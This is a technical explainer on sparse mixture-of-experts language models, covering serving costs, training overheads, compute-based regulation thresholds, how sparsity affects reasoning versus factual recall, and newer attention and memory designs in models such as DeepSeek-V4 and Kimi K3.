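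| Tokens in the batch | Kimi K3 (gigabytes per token) | Dense, 104 billion | Dense, 2.8 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 52 | 1,400 |
| 56 | 16 | 0.9 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.05 | 1.4 |
| 4,000 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

When serving one user, K3 reads no more weights from memory than the small dense model. With 1,000 users, it reads as many as the large dense model because the batch uses every expert, but it still does only one twenty-seventh as much arithmetic.

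To benefit from that, a provider needs enough tokens per expert to keep the processors busy with arithmetic. A B200 can read roughly 8 terabytes a second and do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. In the time it takes to read one 4-bit parameter, it can do that parameter's arithmetic for about 70 tokens. A dense model therefore needs a batch of about 70 tokens to use the processor fully, while K3's experts need a batch 56 times as large, or about 3,900 tokens. Real systems differ from this estimate, but the factor of 56 comes from K3's design.

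When a model generates text, it processes one token at a time from each conversation, so processing 3,900 tokens together requires 3,900 simultaneous conversations. Prompts make it easier to reach that number, because the model processes all of a prompt's tokens together and one long prompt can supply thousands. A large provider can have enough users throughout the day. A provider with 50 simultaneous users has to buy the same 1.4 terabytes of memory as one with 1,000 and, according to the table, read about 11 times as much data from memory per token.

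Expert parallelism also works better on large systems. Each expert receives tokens from all the processors, so connecting more processors puts more conversations in the same batch. It also frees memory on each processor. With 64 B200s, each would hold only 23 gigabytes of K3's parameters and could use the rest of its memory for KV caches. Kimi recommends running K3 on systems of 64 or more accelerators (specialised AI processors) because the model runs more efficiently when many of them share fast connections.

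### FLOPs saved and hours saved

GPU hours, the number of graphics processors multiplied by the hours they run, are a better measure of what developers pay for than FLOPs. *dots.llm1 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese social media company Rednote, describes a sparse model that has 142 billion parameters and uses 14 billion per token. Training it took 130,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens. Rednote's figure for Qwen2.5-72B, a dense model from Alibaba with 72 billion parameters, is 340,000. The dense model uses about 5.1 times as many parameters per token but needs only 2.6 times as many GPU hours.

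At an estimated 6 FLOPs per active parameter per token, each processor completed about 180 trillion useful operations a second on the sparse model and 350 trillion on the dense one. Sparsity therefore roughly halved the processors' useful speed, even though Rednote had worked to avoid this. It overlapped exchanges with computation, and its routine for multiplying many small expert matrices was on average 14% faster than Nvidia's in the forward pass and 7% faster in the backward pass.

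The comparison has some weaknesses. Rednote's figure for the dense model is based on Rednote's own software, so it isn't the GPU time Alibaba actually used. Rednote also claims a fourfold saving over all of pretraining (1.46 million GPU hours against 6.12 million), but part of that comes from using 11.2 trillion tokens instead of 18 trillion. The two models had similar benchmark scores before further training, with averages of 75.7 and 76.3 in English and 59.6 and 59.0 in coding. But their training data differed, so the scores don't isolate the effect of sparsity.

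*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) measured a similar overhead in much smaller models, with up to 590 million parameters. Models with 4, 16 and 32 experts took 1.17, 1.44 and 1.69 times as many GPU hours as single-expert models of the same nominal size trained on the same amount of text. Some of this overhead may be specific to small models. Sarkar and colleagues note that a small expert layer consists of many tiny operations, which the computer can't always start fast enough to keep the GPU busy.

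### The best design for a given cluster

The scaling laws in the previous section give the best model for a fixed number of FLOPs. In practice, a developer has a certain number of processors for a certain number of days, and the model's design affects how many useful FLOPs those processors can deliver. Sarkar and colleagues built a search method, MOSAIC, that takes this into account.

The method combines predictions of loss and utilisation, which is the useful arithmetic in a training run as a share of what the processors could do at peak speed. To predict loss, the researchers trained about 150 sparse models with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters, and fitted a formula based on total size, sparsity, amount of text and the width of the experts. To predict utilisation, they timed basic operations on B200s and wrote a program. Its average error was 9% to 13% in tests on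 32 to 512 processors with models of up to 18 billion active parameters. The method then searches thousands of designs and ways of dividing them among processors, rejects those that don't fit in memory or in the time available, and returns the one with the lowest predicted loss.

If only FLOPs count, the best choice under the formula is the sparsest model in the tested range, which leaves more than 98% of its parameters unused for each token. But on 512 processors, the sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per useful FLOP as the least sparse one. In a separate comparison at fixed sparsity, the narrowest experts took 2.7 times as long as the widest.

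For 256 B200 GPUs running for 20 days, MOSAIC recommends a model with 14.5 billion active parameters and about 330 billion in total, trained on 1.42 trillion tokens. Each layer has 96 routed experts and uses two of them for each token, and each expert is a quarter as wide as the dense feed-forward network it replaces. The predicted utilisation is only 12.4%. Another design, with fewer and wider experts, would complete 58% more useful arithmetic in the same time but end with a higher loss. The best design therefore balances learning per FLOP against hardware utilisation.

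The researchers also varied the training time from 10 to 40 days and the cluster from 128 to 1,024 processors. The recommended share of unused parameters stayed between about 91.5% and 96.3%, with no clear trend. Larger clusters mostly led to more active parameters, up to 58 billion. The current open-weight models DeepSeek-V4-Pro (96.9% unused) and Kimi K3 (96.3%) are close to this range, though their developers used other methods and probably other hardware.

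To test the rankings, the team trained four of the designs on real hardware, and their measured utilisation fell in the predicted order. The most informative comparison was between a model with 250 billion parameters and a model with 126 billion that had narrower experts. The smaller model had the lower loss for most of the run when measured by FLOPs, but the larger one moved ahead much earlier when measured by hardware time. By the end the gap was too small to distinguish from noise, so this is only modest support.

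The exact designs are less reliable than the general approach, as the researchers say. The 256-processor recommendation uses about 150 times as much compute as the largest training run used to fit the loss formula. Their software was fairly basic, and faster exchanges would make narrow experts and sparser models more attractive. The search also ignored the cost of serving the finished model and allowed at most 150 training tokens per active parameter, whereas V4-Pro had over 670.

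### Who can build one and who can run one

Even with these losses, sparsity lets more companies train a capable model. Rednote's training run took 1.46 million GPU hours, which is about a month on 2,000 GPUs. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, that would cost about $3 million. Experiments, failed runs, data and staff would add to that, and a frontier model costs much more.

Users benefit as well, because several developers of large sparse models release the parameters, and these models are not far behind the best closed ones. DeepSeek estimates from benchmark results that V4-Pro trails the leading closed models by about 3 to 6 months on reasoning. Kimi acknowledges that K3 performs worse overall than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and also reports a noticeable gap in user experience. These are the developers' own assessments, and benchmarks may understate the difference in everyday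 work.

Downloading a model is free, but running it may not be affordable. Few organisations other than cloud providers and large companies have 64 connected accelerators to run K3 on and enough traffic to keep them busy. Most users will instead pay a provider by the token. Kimi charges $15 per million output tokens, which a small company can afford, though it then depends on someone else's hardware.

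Muse Spark Open, which Meta released on 15 October 2026, shows that a single user can run a large sparse model on much less hardware. The Free Press Journal reports that the model has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and that Meta worked with Apple to run it on two linked Mac Studio desktops. Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026) reports that it needs a terabyte of memory, which two 512-gigabyte machines can provide. Four 256-gigabyte machines would also work and cost roughly $38,000.

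Sparsity makes this practical, because the parameters a token doesn't use take up memory but don't slow generation. Apple measured over 36 tokens a second on four Mac Studios, according to Letem světem Applem's *Meta představila Muse Spark Open* (2026), a Czech news report. The memory requirement suggests that each parameter takes about one byte, so generating at that speed means reading about 1.5 terabytes a second. At the same reading speed, a dense model with 816 billion parameters would produce fewer than two tokens a second.

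Generating text this way is still expensive. At Kimi's price for K3, $38,000 would buy about 2.5 billion output tokens. At 36 tokens a second, the desktops would have to run nonstop for more than two years to match that. The comparison is rough because the models differ, Kimi also charges for input, and the desktops might handle several requests at once. But most personal computers are idle for much of the day, while a provider can share its hardware among thousands of users. Local use makes most sense for people who need privacy or control, or who have a steady workload.

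People with ordinary computers need smaller models. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, which it trained to imitate its larger Muse model. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and is meant for local use. At 4 bits per parameter, it would take up about 15 gigabytes.

Sparsity therefore widens access to training more than to serving. More companies can afford to build a strong model, and anyone can download the result, but running it is usually cheapest on a large shared system.

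### Laws that count training compute

Some laws use training compute to determine which models need closer oversight. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. Developers of such models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

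DeepSeek-V4-Pro is very close to this line. For 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, the usual estimate of pretraining compute is

6 × 49 × 10⁹ × 33 × 10¹² ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

This estimate uses only the published sizes. It leaves out the comparison of queries with keys in attention and everything DeepSeek did after pretraining. The Act's preamble (recital 111) counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before release as well as pretraining. Another 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, about 3% of the pretraining estimate, would put V4-Pro over the 10²⁵ threshold. DeepSeek's work on specialist copies after pretraining probably brought the total above it.

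K3 would pass the threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens. Its predecessor, K2, trained on 15.5 trillion.

The bigger problem for such laws is that a given amount of compute now produces a better model. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOPs. V4-Pro's pretraining used about a tenth of that, but by the estimates in the previous section, a dense model would need roughly 0.8 to 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOPs to match its loss on the same text. Two models with similar abilities can therefore fall on opposite sides of a threshold because one is sparse.

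Counting total parameters instead would have the opposite fault, since it would treat K3 like a dense model that needs 27 times as much computation per token. Compute is also practical as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training begins. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines allow estimates based on either the model's design or the hardware used. For a sparse model, the hardware method needs a realistic utilisation figure. If Rednote had assumed the speed it got from the dense model, it would have overestimated its own model's training compute twofold.

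Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the compute threshold, and it can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of parameters, benchmark results or number of users. These powers matter more as developers get more capability from each FLOP, but they require regulators to examine individual models, which takes more time and expertise than checking a compute figure.

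## Do more experts improve reasoning as much as knowledge?

Adding experts improves a model's memory for facts more reliably than its reasoning. In small models, too many experts can make mathematical reasoning worse, and it is unclear whether the same happens in large ones.

The usual explanation is that knowledge depends more on storage than reasoning does. A model has to store each fact somewhere in its parameters, but it can recall one fact without using the parameters that hold the others. Most experts can therefore stay idle for any given token. To work through a sum or a proof, a model applies the same few procedures to new material, so extra computation should help more than extra storage. Adding experts increases storage but not computation per token, so it should improve knowledge more than reasoning.

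Greater sparsity lowers the loss at every compute budget, as Sarkar and colleagues also found. But a model could achieve much of that reduction by learning more facts, so the loss can't show whether reasoning improves as much as knowledge.

### Phone books and graphs

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) used both proofs and experiments to study this question in *Mixture of Parrots*. Their reasoning task was to decide, from a list of links between points, whether there is a two-step path from the start to the destination. They proved that to solve this, a one-layer transformer using one expert per token needs vectors whose length grows almost in proportion to the number of points, however many experts it has. This is because attention has to fit the relevant links into a single vector before the experts receive it, and if that vector is too short, the information is lost.

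A dense one-layer model can solve the problem if the length of its vectors equals the number of points. The number of parameters in a layer grows with the square of the vector length, so a sparse model with 64 experts has the same total as the dense model only if its vectors are an eighth as long. With the same total and enough experts, the vectors are too short to solve the problem.

This theorem doesn't show that experts are useless for reasoning. The limit comes from short vectors, so a developer loses nothing by adding experts if the vectors stay the same length. The proof also covers only one layer, whereas real models have dozens of layers and can write out intermediate steps.

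To study memory, the team considered n random inputs with arbitrary yes-or-no labels. A dense model needs about n parameters to memorise them, because there are 2ⁿ ways to assign the labels and each parameter holds only a few bits. A sparse model also needs about n parameters in total, but only about √(nm) active ones, where m is the length of its vectors. For a million inputs and vectors of 100 numbers, that is roughly 10,000 active parameters instead of a million, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

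The experiments showed the same pattern. The team trained 12-layer models to memorise invented phone books with 100,000 to 3 million entries, and recorded the largest book each model could recall with at least 90% accuracy. For both dense and sparse models, that size depended on total parameters. One sparse model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times that many parameters. On a second task, finding shortest paths in new 50-point graphs, extra experts helped little, and active parameters predicted performance better than total parameters did.

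The team then trained 20-layer models on about 65 billion tokens of general text or mathematics. Compared with dense models with the same total parameters, sparse models did as well on questions about the world but worse on commonsense and mathematical reasoning. This comparison favors the dense models, which do far more computation per token. Among models with equal loss, the sparse ones were better at knowledge and about equal at reasoning, and they had reached that loss with fewer active parameters. Adding experts therefore improved reasoning for a given amount of computation per token, but it improved knowledge more.

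The sparse models also seem to have memorised more of the mathematics in their training text. Above 159 million parameters, the gap between their accuracy on problems from that text and on new problems was wider than it was for dense models.

### When a lower loss stops helping

Abnar and colleagues also compared sparse models at equal pretraining loss. Loss predicted scores regardless of sparsity on language understanding, commonsense reasoning and world knowledge, but sparser models did worse on reading comprehension. The reading comprehension tests, CoQA and SQuAD, consist of questions about a supplied passage. The team suggested that such tasks "presumably require more 'reasoning'" and that sparser models do worse on them because they do less computation per token, but said this needed further analysis. The result is weak evidence about reasoning in general, especially as the commonsense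 tasks showed no such effect.

*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) reports a broader set of experiments. The models had 16 layers, vectors of 512 to 2,048 numbers, and 8 to 256 experts per layer, and each token used 2 to 16 of those experts. Every model in the main experiments trained on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematics. Adding experts while keeping the vector length and the number of selected experts (k) fixed therefore increased the total parameters without changing the training compute.

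Adding experts steadily lowered the training loss. It also raised scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose at first and then fell while the training loss was still improving. Sparser designs did better at mathematics in models with few active parameters, but less sparse designs did better in models with more. A separate set of models trained mostly on Python code showed the same shift on two programming tests.

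The team traced this to two quantities, one of which is the computation per token. Among models with the same training loss, those that selected more experts did better at mathematics. The number of experts selected (k) doesn't seem to matter in itself, because changing it had a negligible effect when the team kept the active parameters constant.

The other is the number of training tokens per total parameter. Mathematics scores peaked at a ratio of around 20, while scores on memory tasks kept improving as the ratio fell. With 125 billion tokens, a ratio of 20 means a model of about 6 billion parameters. Beyond that size, each expert may get too little text. If a layer selects two of 8 experts for each token, each expert trains on about 31 billion tokens on average, but if it selects two of 256, each gets less than 1 billion.

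Reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems raised the models' accuracy, but those with too many experts still did worse than those with fewer. The same happened in a separate test, where the researchers had each model answer every question 128 times and took the most common answer. In a model trained to select two of its 128 experts, selecting four only at test time sometimes improved single answers, but selecting two was best when the researchers took the most common answer.

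The results in the paper's appendix are less clear-cut than those in its abstract. The decline eased as the number of answers grew in models that selected eight experts, but worsened in models that selected two. Removing GSM8K problems and their imitations from the pretraining text did not change the pattern before reinforcement learning, but it changed the pattern afterwards in ways the researchers left for future work.

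The bigger difficulty is that adding experts raised sparsity and lowered the tokens per parameter at the same time, so the main experiments can't show whether sparsity itself hurts reasoning or whether the experts needed more text. Nakamura and colleagues say that with more text the best design might be sparser, even for reasoning. They trained one model on a trillion tokens, but it had only 16 experts per layer. Its TriviaQA score rose from 27.9% to 53.5%, while its GSM8K score rose only from 31.8% to 36.3%. Most of the extra text came from the web, and by the paper's breakdown of sources the mathematical text only about doubled while the total rose eightfold, which may explain why GSM8K improved so much less.

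Two other findings make the division between memory and reasoning look less clear. At equal training loss, models trained with a lower learning rate were better at mathematics, so sparsity isn't the only factor that can change reasoning performance without changing loss. Jelassi's team also classifies HellaSwag as a reasoning test, while Nakamura's classifies it as a memory test.

### DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro

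Two large models from the same developer show a similar pattern. The table compares the base versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion total parameters, 13 billion active) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6 trillion total, 49 billion active), which have only been pretrained. The scores come from *DeepSeek-V4*, and the last column shows how Pro's share of wrong answers differs from Flash's.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Flash | Pro | Change in errors |
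|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Short factual questions | 30.1 | 55.2 | −36% |
| FACTS Parametric | Recall of facts | 33.9 | 62.6 | −43% |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 68.3 | 73.5 | −16% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 57.4 | 64.5 | −17% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 90.8 | 92.6 | −20% |
| MGSM | School mathematics in several languages | 85.7 | 84.4 | +9% |
| CMath | School mathematics in Chinese | 93.6 | 90.9 | +42% |
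| HumanEval | Short programs | 69.5 | 76.8 | −24% |
| BigCodeBench | Programs that use software libraries | 56.8 | 59.2 | −6% |

Scores improved most on the two tests of factual recall. They improved less on mathematics and code, and Pro did worse than Flash on two of the mathematics tests, although scores above 90 leave little room to measure progress. But on TriviaQA, another knowledge test, Pro made only 16% fewer errors than Flash, perhaps because most of its questions are about well-known facts that a smaller model can also store.

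This comparison can't isolate the effect of sparsity, because Pro has 5.6 times as many total parameters as Flash, 3.8 times as many active parameters, and more layers. Data and training methods also matter. DeepSeek's previous base model, V3.2, has 671 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Flash, but scored slightly lower on SimpleQA Verified (28.3).

The finished models can also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, with "High" and "Max" settings for its length. DeepSeek reports that Flash performs comparably to Pro on reasoning tasks with a larger thinking budget, and its scores mostly support this.

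| Benchmark | Flash, Max | Pro, High | Pro, Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 34.1 | 46.2 | 57.9 |
| HMMT February 2026 (competition mathematics) | 94.8 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 88.4 | 88.0 | 89.8 |
| Apex (very hard mathematics) | 33.0 | 27.4 | 38.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 91.6 | 89.8 | 93.5 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (multi-step computer tasks) | 56.9 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

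With its longest reasoning, Flash scores slightly higher than Pro does at its High setting on all three mathematics tests and LiveCodeBench, but it stays 12 points behind on SimpleQA Verified, which tests factual recall. Reasoning raises Flash's score on that test from 23.1 to 34.1, and it raises Pro's by just as much. A model can make up for doing less computation per token by writing more tokens, but it can't work out an arbitrary fact that it never stored. Longer reasoning doesn't close every other gap either, since Flash still trails Pro on Terminal Bench.

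These results are compatible with Nakamura's finding that test-time compute left the pattern unchanged, because the methods differed. Nakamura's team collected many separate answers of at most 1,024 tokens, whereas DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to teach its models to reason at length. Flash is also the less sparse of the two models, so its success with longer reasoning can't show whether such reasoning would repair harm caused by sparsity.

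### What experts respond to

Studies of trained routers mostly suggest that experts specialise in something narrower than a subject, so adding experts may not be like adding subject specialists to a team. In 2024, Mixtral's developers looked for experts that favoured particular parts of the Pile, a large collection of text from sources such as research papers and computer code. They found that routing differed little between sources and concluded that it follows syntax more closely than topic.

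*RouterInterp* (2026) sets out a further test of whether experts specialise by subject. It divides a source's share of an expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. If research papers make up 5% of all tokens but 10% of an expert's tokens, the ratio is 2. If experts were subject specialists, most ratios would be near 0 and a few would be very high. The paper contrasts this with the possibility that each expert handles a collection of tiny, unrelated domains. Ratios near 1 throughout wouldn't rule out specialisation, because experts may divide text by grammar or another feature that cuts across sources.

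*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) examines both which tokens experts receive and how they affect the predictions of OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. In the late layers, many experts promote a narrow set of next tokens, such as the closing brackets in mathematical formulas, whatever the subject of the text. The paper measures specialisation by how far an expert's preferred tokens differ from its layer's average. Experts looked far more specialised when the researchers sorted the vocabulary into many small categories instead of ten broad ones. Some of that difference is expected, because broad categories average out differences between tokens, but the result still counts against the idea that experts specialise in broad subjects.

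A text's subject still has some influence on which experts the router chooses. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) cites earlier evidence that routers choose some experts more often for certain domains, and examines whether routing fully explains how the model's processing differs between domains. If it did, the same units within an expert would matter most whatever the text was about. The researchers found that different units matter in different domains, so a single expert can use different units to handle several subjects.

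Even languages with different scripts share digits, punctuation and names, so these tokens belong to no single expert. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) trains small models on such languages to make the domains as distinct as possible. It lets the router send the shared tokens to any expert and compares its choices with an ideal router's only on the remaining tokens.

It is less certain how much the router's choices matter. A survey, *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), cites work in which fixed, random routers did as well as learned ones or better. This would suggest that much of the benefit comes from having more parameters, and less from matching tokens to the right expert. But Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, found that pushing a trained model towards even routing can do harm. When they fine-tuned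 three open models on mathematics and on classifying users' requests, average accuracy was 68.5% without a load-balancing penalty and 58.6% with the strongest one. The routers may have learned preferences worth keeping, although a strong penalty could also reduce accuracy by competing with the main task.

That experts respond to particular tokens and patterns is consistent with the idea that they mainly store information. But none of these studies tests whether such experts contribute less to reasoning, so the studies don't explain the results on mathematics.

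### Choosing a level of sparsity

The best level of sparsity depends on what the model is for and how much text is available. A developer who wants broad factual knowledge has good reason to add as many experts as memory allows. For reasoning, the evidence favours using fewer experts and putting the remaining compute into more active parameters, unless there is enough good text to train the extra experts.

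The ratio of 20 tokens per total parameter is a rough guide for current models, though it comes from models hundreds of times smaller. V4-Pro trained on about 21 tokens per parameter, Flash on about 113 and Kimi K2 on about 15. Kimi K3 would need 56 trillion tokens to reach 20. By this measure, doubling V4-Pro's experts without adding text would probably help its knowledge and might hurt its reasoning. The ratio may well be different for large models, which also get much more training in reasoning after pretraining.

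Flash uses about a quarter of Pro's computation per token, so it can reason for almost four times as many tokens with the same total computation. It also needs much less memory. The longer reasoning seems worthwhile for mathematics and programming contests, provided that users can wait. Web search could supply facts that a smaller model lacks, but it hasn't closed the gap between Flash and Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Flash trails Pro by 2.9 points without tools and by 3.1 points with search and a Python tool.

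To settle the question, a developer could vary total and active parameters separately in large models. For example, it could train six models on the same 5 trillion tokens, with either 10 or 40 billion active parameters and 200, 400 or 800 billion in total. To separate the effect of sparsity from a shortage of text, it would then retrain the 200- and 800-billion-parameter models with 10 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens of the same mixture. Every model would get the same reinforcement learning and be tested on recall and reasoning at several thinking budgets. By the usual estimate, the eight pretraining runs would take about 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, around 70% of the compute for V4-Pro's pretraining. If the 800-billion-parameter model reasoned worse than the 200-billion one after 5 trillion tokens but equally well when both were trained on 20 trillion, a shortage of text would be the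 likely cause. If it still reasoned worse, sparsity itself would be the more likely cause.

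## How has the rest of the transformer changed?

Mixture-of-experts layers reduce the computation in the feed-forward networks but leave attention unchanged, and attention takes more computation as the text grows. Developers have therefore redesigned attention. The large open-weight models of 2026 store less about each earlier token, compare each new token with fewer earlier ones, or replace most attention layers with layers that keep a fixed-size memory. Some also connect their layers in a new way.

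### Why long text is expensive

Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. The KV cache also grows with every token, since any earlier key may match a later query.

Kimi K3, which accepts up to a million tokens, gives a sense of the scale. Each of its 93 layers has 96 heads, the attention operations that run side by side. If every layer used ordinary attention, with keys and values of 128 numbers, a token that followed a million others would need

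4 × 96 × 128 × 93 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.6 × 10¹² FLOPs

to compare its queries with the earlier keys and add up the weighted values. The model's 104 billion active parameters need only about 2.1 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token, so these comparisons would take 22 times as much arithmetic as everything else. The two would be equal at about 45,000 tokens.

The cache would be just as impractical. Each token would add 2 × 96 × 128 numbers per layer, or 4.6 megabytes across all layers at two bytes per number. A single conversation of a million tokens would take 4.6 terabytes, three times the memory that K3's parameters need.

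Short chats never come near these lengths, but long reasoning and agents do. Agents are systems that work through a task using software tools, and their text includes the files they have opened, the output of programs they have run and their own notes. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the quadratic growth in attention's computation as a limit on further gains from test-time compute. Large caches also reduce the number of users who can share a set of processors, which is a problem for sparse models because they need many simultaneous users to run efficiently.

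### Compressing keys and values

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 with its V2 model, shrinks each token's entry in the cache. A learned matrix turns the token's vector into a short latent vector, shared by all the heads, which the model stores in place of the full keys and values. Other matrices rebuild each head's key and value from it when the layer runs. According to codepointer, K3's latent vectors have 512 numbers, and another 64 go directly into every head's key. One layer therefore stores 576 numbers per token instead of 24,576, about 43 times fewer. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) describes the same 576-number layout in the smaller Kimi-VL. The drawback is that the heads' keys and values can't vary independently, because they all come from the same few hundred numbers.

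K3 uses latent attention in only 24 layers. The other 69 have a fixed-size memory, described below. The table uses codepointer's figures to compare the cache for a million tokens under three designs. The last column shows how many million-token conversations would fit on 64 B200 processors after loading K3's parameters.

| Attention in K3's 93 layers | Cache for a million tokens | Conversations that fit |
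|---|---|---|
| Ordinary in all layers | 4.6 terabytes | 2 |
| Latent in all layers | 107 gigabytes | 93 |
| Latent in 24, fixed-size memory in 69 (actual design) | 28 gigabytes | about 360 |

Latent attention saves memory, but the model still compares each new token with every earlier one, so the amount of computation grows with the length of the text.

### Attending to selected or compressed entries

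DeepSeek-V4 reduces the number of cache entries as well as their size. Most of its layers alternate between two kinds of attention. In compressed sparse attention, the model uses learned weights to merge the entries of every four tokens into one. A small component called an indexer scores all the merged entries against the new token, and the main attention reads only the highest-scoring ones (1,024 in V4-Pro). In heavily compressed attention, the model merges the entries of every 128 tokens into one and reads all the merged entries.

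After a million tokens, a sparse layer scores 250,000 entries and reads 1,024 of them, while a heavily compressed layer reads about 7,800. A new token can use only completed blocks, because a block still being filled could contain later tokens. Both kinds of layer therefore also keep the last 128 tokens uncompressed, so that the model can still use the nearest words.

*DeepSeek-V4* estimates that, with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOPs per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs. For V4-Flash, the figures are 10% and 7%. V3.2 is a demanding baseline because it already used sparse attention, but some of the saving comes from storing and computing with lower-precision numbers. The saving is specific to long texts. On short ones, V4-Pro probably needs more arithmetic than V3.2 because it has more active parameters.

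DeepSeek also compares V4's cache with a common older design in which groups of heads share eight sets of keys and values. In a model with V4-Pro's 61 layers, that design would take 250 gigabytes for a million tokens. V4's cache is about 2% of that size, or 5 gigabytes.

Like a router, an indexer is hard to train because selecting the top entries provides no gradient to learn from. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026), an August paper from Alibaba, describes one solution. The team first trained a model with full attention, then trained an indexer for 1,000 steps to imitate that attention's weights. Switching to sparse attention at this point made results clearly worse, but training the indexer and the model together for a period restored them.

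Qwen's indexer scores blocks of four tokens and selects up to 512 blocks. The main attention then reads the original tokens in those blocks. This reduces computation but doesn't shrink the main cache. At a million tokens, attention ran 7.6 times faster when reading a prompt and 4.9 times faster when generating text.

Selecting tokens did little harm to quality. The sparse version averaged 76.8 on eight standard benchmarks, against 75.9 for full attention. On MRCR, a test of finding the right item among several similar ones in a long conversation, full attention scored 94.2 at 256,000 tokens and the sparse version 93.0. The team had trained the sparse version on texts of 256,000 tokens, and both versions did much worse beyond that length. Full attention scored 30.7 at 512,000 tokens and 20.7 at a million, while the sparse version scored 40.5 and 26.4. A model can therefore fail to find information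 even when its cache is complete.

### Replacing the cache with a fixed-size memory

Linear attention avoids a growing cache by leaving out softmax. The output of a head is then the sum of (q · k_i) v_i over all earlier tokens, where q is the new token's query and k_i and v_i are the key and value of token i. Each term can also be written as

qᵀ (k_i v_iᵀ)

The part in brackets is a 128 × 128 table of every number in the key multiplied by every number in the value. It doesn't involve the query, so the model can add each token's table to one running matrix S and discard the key and value. The output is qᵀS, which takes the same amount of computation at token ten and at token one million. Softmax attention can't be computed this way, because each weight depends on the query and all the keys together.

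Values stored in this memory can interfere with each other. Suppose each key has two numbers and each value has one. The model stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and then 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8), so S is (5, 0) + (6, 8) = (11, 8). Looking up the first key now returns 11 instead of 5, and looking up the second returns 13 instead of 10.

Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba uses in its Qwen models, reduces the problem by correcting the memory instead of only adding to it. For each token it computes

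S̃ = αS
e = v − S̃ᵀk
S_new = S̃ + β k eᵀ

The factor α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old contents to keep. The difference e is the gap between the new value and what the memory already returns for that key, and β sets how much of that gap to write. In the example, with α = β = 1, the memory returns 3 for the second key before the update, so the gap is 7 and S becomes (9.2, 5.6). The second key now returns exactly 10, but the update has also changed what the first key returns, from 5 to 9.2.

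Ordinary attention can avoid this because it keeps both pairs and softmax can exaggerate the difference between their scores. A query of (1, 0) gives the two keys scores of 1 and 0.6. If the model has learned to make its scores ten times larger, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, and the output is 5.1.

Kimi Delta Attention, the fixed-size memory in K3, gives each row of the matrix its own fading rate, so a head can keep some contents for a long time and clear others quickly. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with this method in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points. This is useful support from outside Moonshot, which invented the method.

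State-space layers, of which Mamba is the best known, also carry a fixed-size state that fades as new tokens arrive. Mamba-2 doesn't correct old entries before writing new ones. Moonshot tested Mamba-2 on three synthetic tasks: reproducing a palindrome, recalling the value stored under one of many keys, and tracking a stack of items. According to codepointer, Mamba-2 scored zero on all three once sequences reached 1,024 tokens, while Kimi Delta Attention matched or beat Gated DeltaNet at every length up to 2,048.

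None of these methods can guarantee exact recall of an arbitrary detail from far back. For example, an agent may need a serial number from a file it opened 800,000 tokens earlier, when nothing marked the number as important. A cache still has a separate entry for each digit, but the fixed memory has blended the digits with everything that came after. This happens because a 128-number key has room for only 128 directions at right angles, so with more tokens than that, some keys must overlap and their values mix. The memory is large enough in raw storage, since K3's fixed memories take about 230 megabytes in total and a million tokens of plain English take about 4.

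Most models of this kind therefore keep some full attention. K3 uses it in every fourth layer and in the last one, and Qwen's design also uses it in one layer in four. These layers soon take up most of the memory because their cache keeps growing, so K3's design can never reduce memory use by more than a factor of 93/24, or 3.9, compared with latent attention throughout. Developers now combine the remedies. Qwen's sparse attention replaces the full attention in its hybrid model. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November 2026, keeps K3's 69 fixed-memory layers and uses DeepSeek's sparse attention in the other 24.

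### New connections between layers

In an ordinary transformer, the residual stream is the sum of all earlier outputs, each with the same weight. By layer 60, that sum has more than a hundred terms, and the later ones can obscure an early one.

Hyper-connections replace the single stream with several parallel ones, four in DeepSeek-V4. If X holds the four vectors as rows, each layer F updates them by

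X_new = BX + C F(AX)

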